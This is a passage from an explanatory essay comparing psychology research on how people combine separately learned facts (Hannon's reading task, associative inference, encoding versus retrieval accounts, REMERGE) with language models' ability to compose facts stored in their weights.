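Questions that combine an exhibit with prior knowledge are like questions that give a model one fact in its prompt and require it to recall the other. Brenda Hannon and Meredyth Daneman designed a reading task that separates the skill of combining a text with prior knowledge from reasoning within the text. Hannon (2019), in *Not All Factors Contribute Equally to European-American and Hispanic Students' SAT Scores*, describes a passage from the task. The passage is about three invented animals. A MIRT is like a bigger, longer-necked ostrich, and a COFT is like a small robin, also with extra neck length. A FILP is like a COFT, but it is even smaller, its neck is even longer, and it nests on land.

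Readers then judge whether statements that test four skills are true or false. The last example in the table is Hannon's, and the others illustrate the remaining skills.

| Skill | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text memory | A MIRT is larger than an ostrich | One sentence of the passage |
| Text inference | A FILP is smaller than a robin | Two sentences of the passage |
| Knowledge access | Ostriches don't fly | Prior knowledge |
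| Knowledge integration | Like penguins, MIRTs don't fly | The passage and prior knowledge |

To judge the last statement, the reader has to use the passage to connect the MIRT to the ostrich, then use prior knowledge to connect the ostrich to its inability to fly. This is the prompt-first order. The other three kinds of statement help explain a failure, much as single-fact questions do for models. A reader who gets the last statement wrong may have forgotten the passage, not know that ostriches can't fly, or know both facts but fail to combine them.

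Hannon used only the knowledge-integration statements in a study of what predicts scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Performance on those statements and on a test of working memory together accounted for 24% of the variation in scores among 455 students. This shows that the ability to integrate knowledge varies among people in a way that matters for schoolwork, but Hannon didn't compare it with inference within the text.

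The task is the closest human parallel to combining facts from the prompt with facts from the weights. However, readers have to remember the passage, because it is no longer on the screen when the statements appear, whereas a model can attend to its prompt throughout. The inference is also less certain than in a typical two-hop question, since an animal could resemble an ostrich and still fly.

The museum experiments suggest that prior knowledge helps people less than one might expect. The poem group scored 31% on questions that combined a new fact with prior knowledge and 28% on questions that combined two new facts, a difference small enough to be chance. The first kind of question requires remembering only one new fact, so if people had the prior knowledge and always used it, they should have scored about 49%, as they did on the one-fact questions.

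Forgetting the exhibit therefore can't easily explain all of these failures. Some people may have lacked the prior knowledge, and others may not have thought to use it because the questions were often fairly open-ended. For example, to answer a question about what natural materials Native Americans might use to dye porcupine quills, the reader had to remember that the quills in the exhibit were red and then think of something red, such as berries.

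### Pairs of unrelated items

Psychologists also study a simpler version of the problem, called associative inference. People learn that A goes with B and later that B goes with C, then have to work out that A goes with C. In Varga and Bauer's example, people learn that a chair goes with a basketball, then that the basketball goes with a blender, and have to choose whether the chair goes with the blender or a butterfly. The pairs are arbitrary, so general knowledge doesn't help. Rats can do a related task in which they learn an order of odors from overlapping pairs.

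Shing, Finke and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating across memory episodes*, compared children aged 9 to 10, adolescents aged 12 to 13 and young adults. Accuracy rose with age both at inferring A–C pairs and on separate pairs that required no inference, so at least part of the improvement in inference may come from better memory.

A more detailed study links success at inference directly to memory for the pairs. Mohd Ikhsan, Bisby and colleagues (2020), in *EPS mid-career prize 2018*, built chains of pairs linking an object, a place, a famous person and an animal, such as hammer–beach, beach–Einstein and Einstein–dog. People saw each pair for three seconds and imagined the two items interacting. Later, they had six seconds to answer questions such as which of three people went with the hammer. The researchers tested these inferences before testing the pairs, because testing the pairs first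 would have reminded people of them.

People's accuracy at inferring the link between the hammer and Einstein tracked the product of their accuracy on the hammer–beach and beach–Einstein pairs. A person with 80% accuracy on each pair, for example, would remember both pairs for about 64% of the inferences. Accuracy on the Einstein–dog pair, which the inference doesn't need, didn't predict accuracy on the inference. This is as one would expect if people recall the beach from the hammer and then Einstein from the beach.

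### Linking facts while learning or when asked

Researchers disagree about when people connect facts they learned separately. On the encoding account, reading that pips contain cyanide reminds a person that apple seeds are pips, and the two facts become linked in memory before anyone asks about them. On the retrieval account, the person stores the facts separately and combines them only when a question requires it. In language models, the encoding account is like adding the conclusion to the training data, and the retrieval account is like latent composition.

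Much of the evidence for the encoding account comes from brain activity. Daphna Shohamy and Anthony Wagner (2008) taught people overlapping pairs of faces and scenes. They found that activity during learning in the midbrain and the hippocampus, which is important for remembering particular events, was related to later success at inference. Varga and Bauer note that only two of the 24 participants reported noticing how the pairs were related, so people may link memories without realizing it. Dagmar Zeithamova, Alison Preston and colleagues later found signs in brain scans that people reactivate the first pair while they study the second, and those who did so more strongly were better at inference.

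Varga and Manns looked for similar signs with real facts. They used 32 scalp electrodes to record the brain waves of 80 adults as each sentence ended. They measured how closely waves of 9 to 12 cycles per second rose and fell together across the scalp. They interpret this shared rhythm as a sign that distant parts of the brain are coordinating.

In the half of the group that later scored higher, this coordination was stronger for the second fact in a pair than for the first. The increase began toward the back of the head about 1.2 seconds after the last word appeared and reached the front at about 2 seconds. Varga and Manns suggest that people recalled the earlier fact and then combined it with the new one.

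Dividing the same people by working memory instead didn't produce this pattern, so it probably doesn't just reflect greater mental capacity. But the two sentences in each pair ended with the same word, and the higher-scoring people may simply have paid more attention and noticed the repetition. The analysis also covers only the learning phase, and the same people may have done further work when they heard the questions.

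In *Integrating educational knowledge* (2018), van Kesteren, Krabbendam and Meeter asked students to recall the earlier fact deliberately. The students learned to link an unfamiliar word to a picture, and then to a short description, all based on topics from their courses. While reading the description, they tried to recall the picture and rated how strongly it came to mind. Later they saw only the description and had to say which picture went with it.

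In two experiments, students who had recalled a picture more strongly were more likely to connect it with the description later. This supports the encoding account, but it doesn't show that reactivation caused the improvement, because the researchers measured reactivation rather than controlling it. Some items may just be easy to remember, which would produce both a high rating and a correct answer. In one experiment, the researchers tried to encourage reactivation by showing the word alone for 1.5 seconds before the description appeared, but this made no significant difference.

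Prior knowledge mattered too. Students recalled the picture about 60% of the time when it fit the description and about 41% when it didn't, although they had remembered about 97% of the word–picture pairs just before reading the descriptions.

Results from the chains of objects, places, people and animals support the retrieval account. If people had merged hammer–beach and beach–Einstein into one memory, remembering one pair should have made them more likely to remember the other. Mohd Ikhsan and colleagues found no such relationship for these chains, but they did find it when people had also studied the third pair, hammer–Einstein. People therefore seem to have stored the pairs in a chain separately and connected them during the test.

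REMERGE, a computer model by Dharshan Kumaran and James McClelland (2012), shows how this could work. It keeps a separate record of each pair. The cue A activates the record of A–B, which activates B. The model then feeds B back in as a cue, which activates the record of B–C and then C. Like a looped transformer, it needs only one copy of each pair because it uses the same memory for both steps. REMERGE shows that a memory system can make inferences without merging its records, but it doesn't show that the brain works this way.

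Response times also suggest that people do some of the combining when they are asked a question. In a second experiment by Varga and Bauer, students who knew that some of the facts could be combined spent longer on the questions they got wrong than students who didn't know, presumably because they were searching their memories for the missing fact. There was no such difference on the questions they got right.

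Both accounts could be correct for different facts or different people. Someone who notices that two sentences mention pips can connect them immediately, but others can still make the connection later. People also have less need to work out an answer again once they have done it. Varga and Bauer found that students could still produce the facts they had derived a week later.

### Comparing people with models

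The most important difference is that people have time to think. Varga and Manns's test took about 15 minutes for 30 questions, and half a minute per question is long enough to think "apple seeds are pips" and then ask what pips contain. This silent reasoning resembles the written reasoning that lets models chain stored facts. Even the six-second limit in the experiment with chains leaves time to recall one pair and then the other. Tests of latent composition don't give models this opportunity. Because people had it, their success in these experiments doesn't show that they can combine facts in a single step.

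The participants in Varga and Manns's experiment also learned the facts close together. They read 60 sentences in about 10 minutes, so related sentences were typically 30 to 50 seconds apart. A participant who still had the first fact in mind when reading the second was more like a model with both facts in its prompt. Llama did not have this advantage with Russ and Hay. Combining facts learned months or years apart would be a closer human parallel to composing facts from pretraining.

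Llama, however, got more practice, because it trained on many paraphrases of each fact, whereas a student reads each sentence once. As a result, people forget many of the facts, while the fine-tuned models remember nearly all of them but fail to combine them.

The test for people is harder in one respect. The related sentences in Varga and Bauer's experiment ended with the same word, so students always had to use one of them in reverse. They read that a sculpture made from a urinal is called *Fountain*, but the question required them to go from *Fountain* to the urinal. A model fine-tuned on these sentences might fail because of the reversal curse alone. In the pips example, most readers were also probably fairly unfamiliar with "pips" as a word for apple seeds, yet people could use it as a bridge without the kind of practice that models seem to need.

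People may be able to combine facts they learned separately because they can remember reading a particular sentence. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues connect this ability to the theory of complementary learning systems, which holds that the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general patterns from many of them. The original argument for having two systems was that new memories could otherwise overwrite old knowledge.

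Lampinen and colleagues propose a second benefit. Slow learning may tie a fact to the task in which a person or model learned it, whereas recalling the original experience makes all its details available for a new purpose. Remembering the sentence about pips would then be like putting a training document back into a model's prompt, which improved their small transformers' performance. The hippocampus also replays experiences during rest, which may let people draw some conclusions before they need them, much as developers can add inferences to a model's training data.

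The evidence that this depends on the hippocampus is mixed. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas impairs some kinds of latent learning, the ability that the rats showed in the maze, but leaves others intact. Unlike the small transformers, people also have to find the right memory themselves. A person who has read both sentences may still not think of pips when asked about apple seeds.
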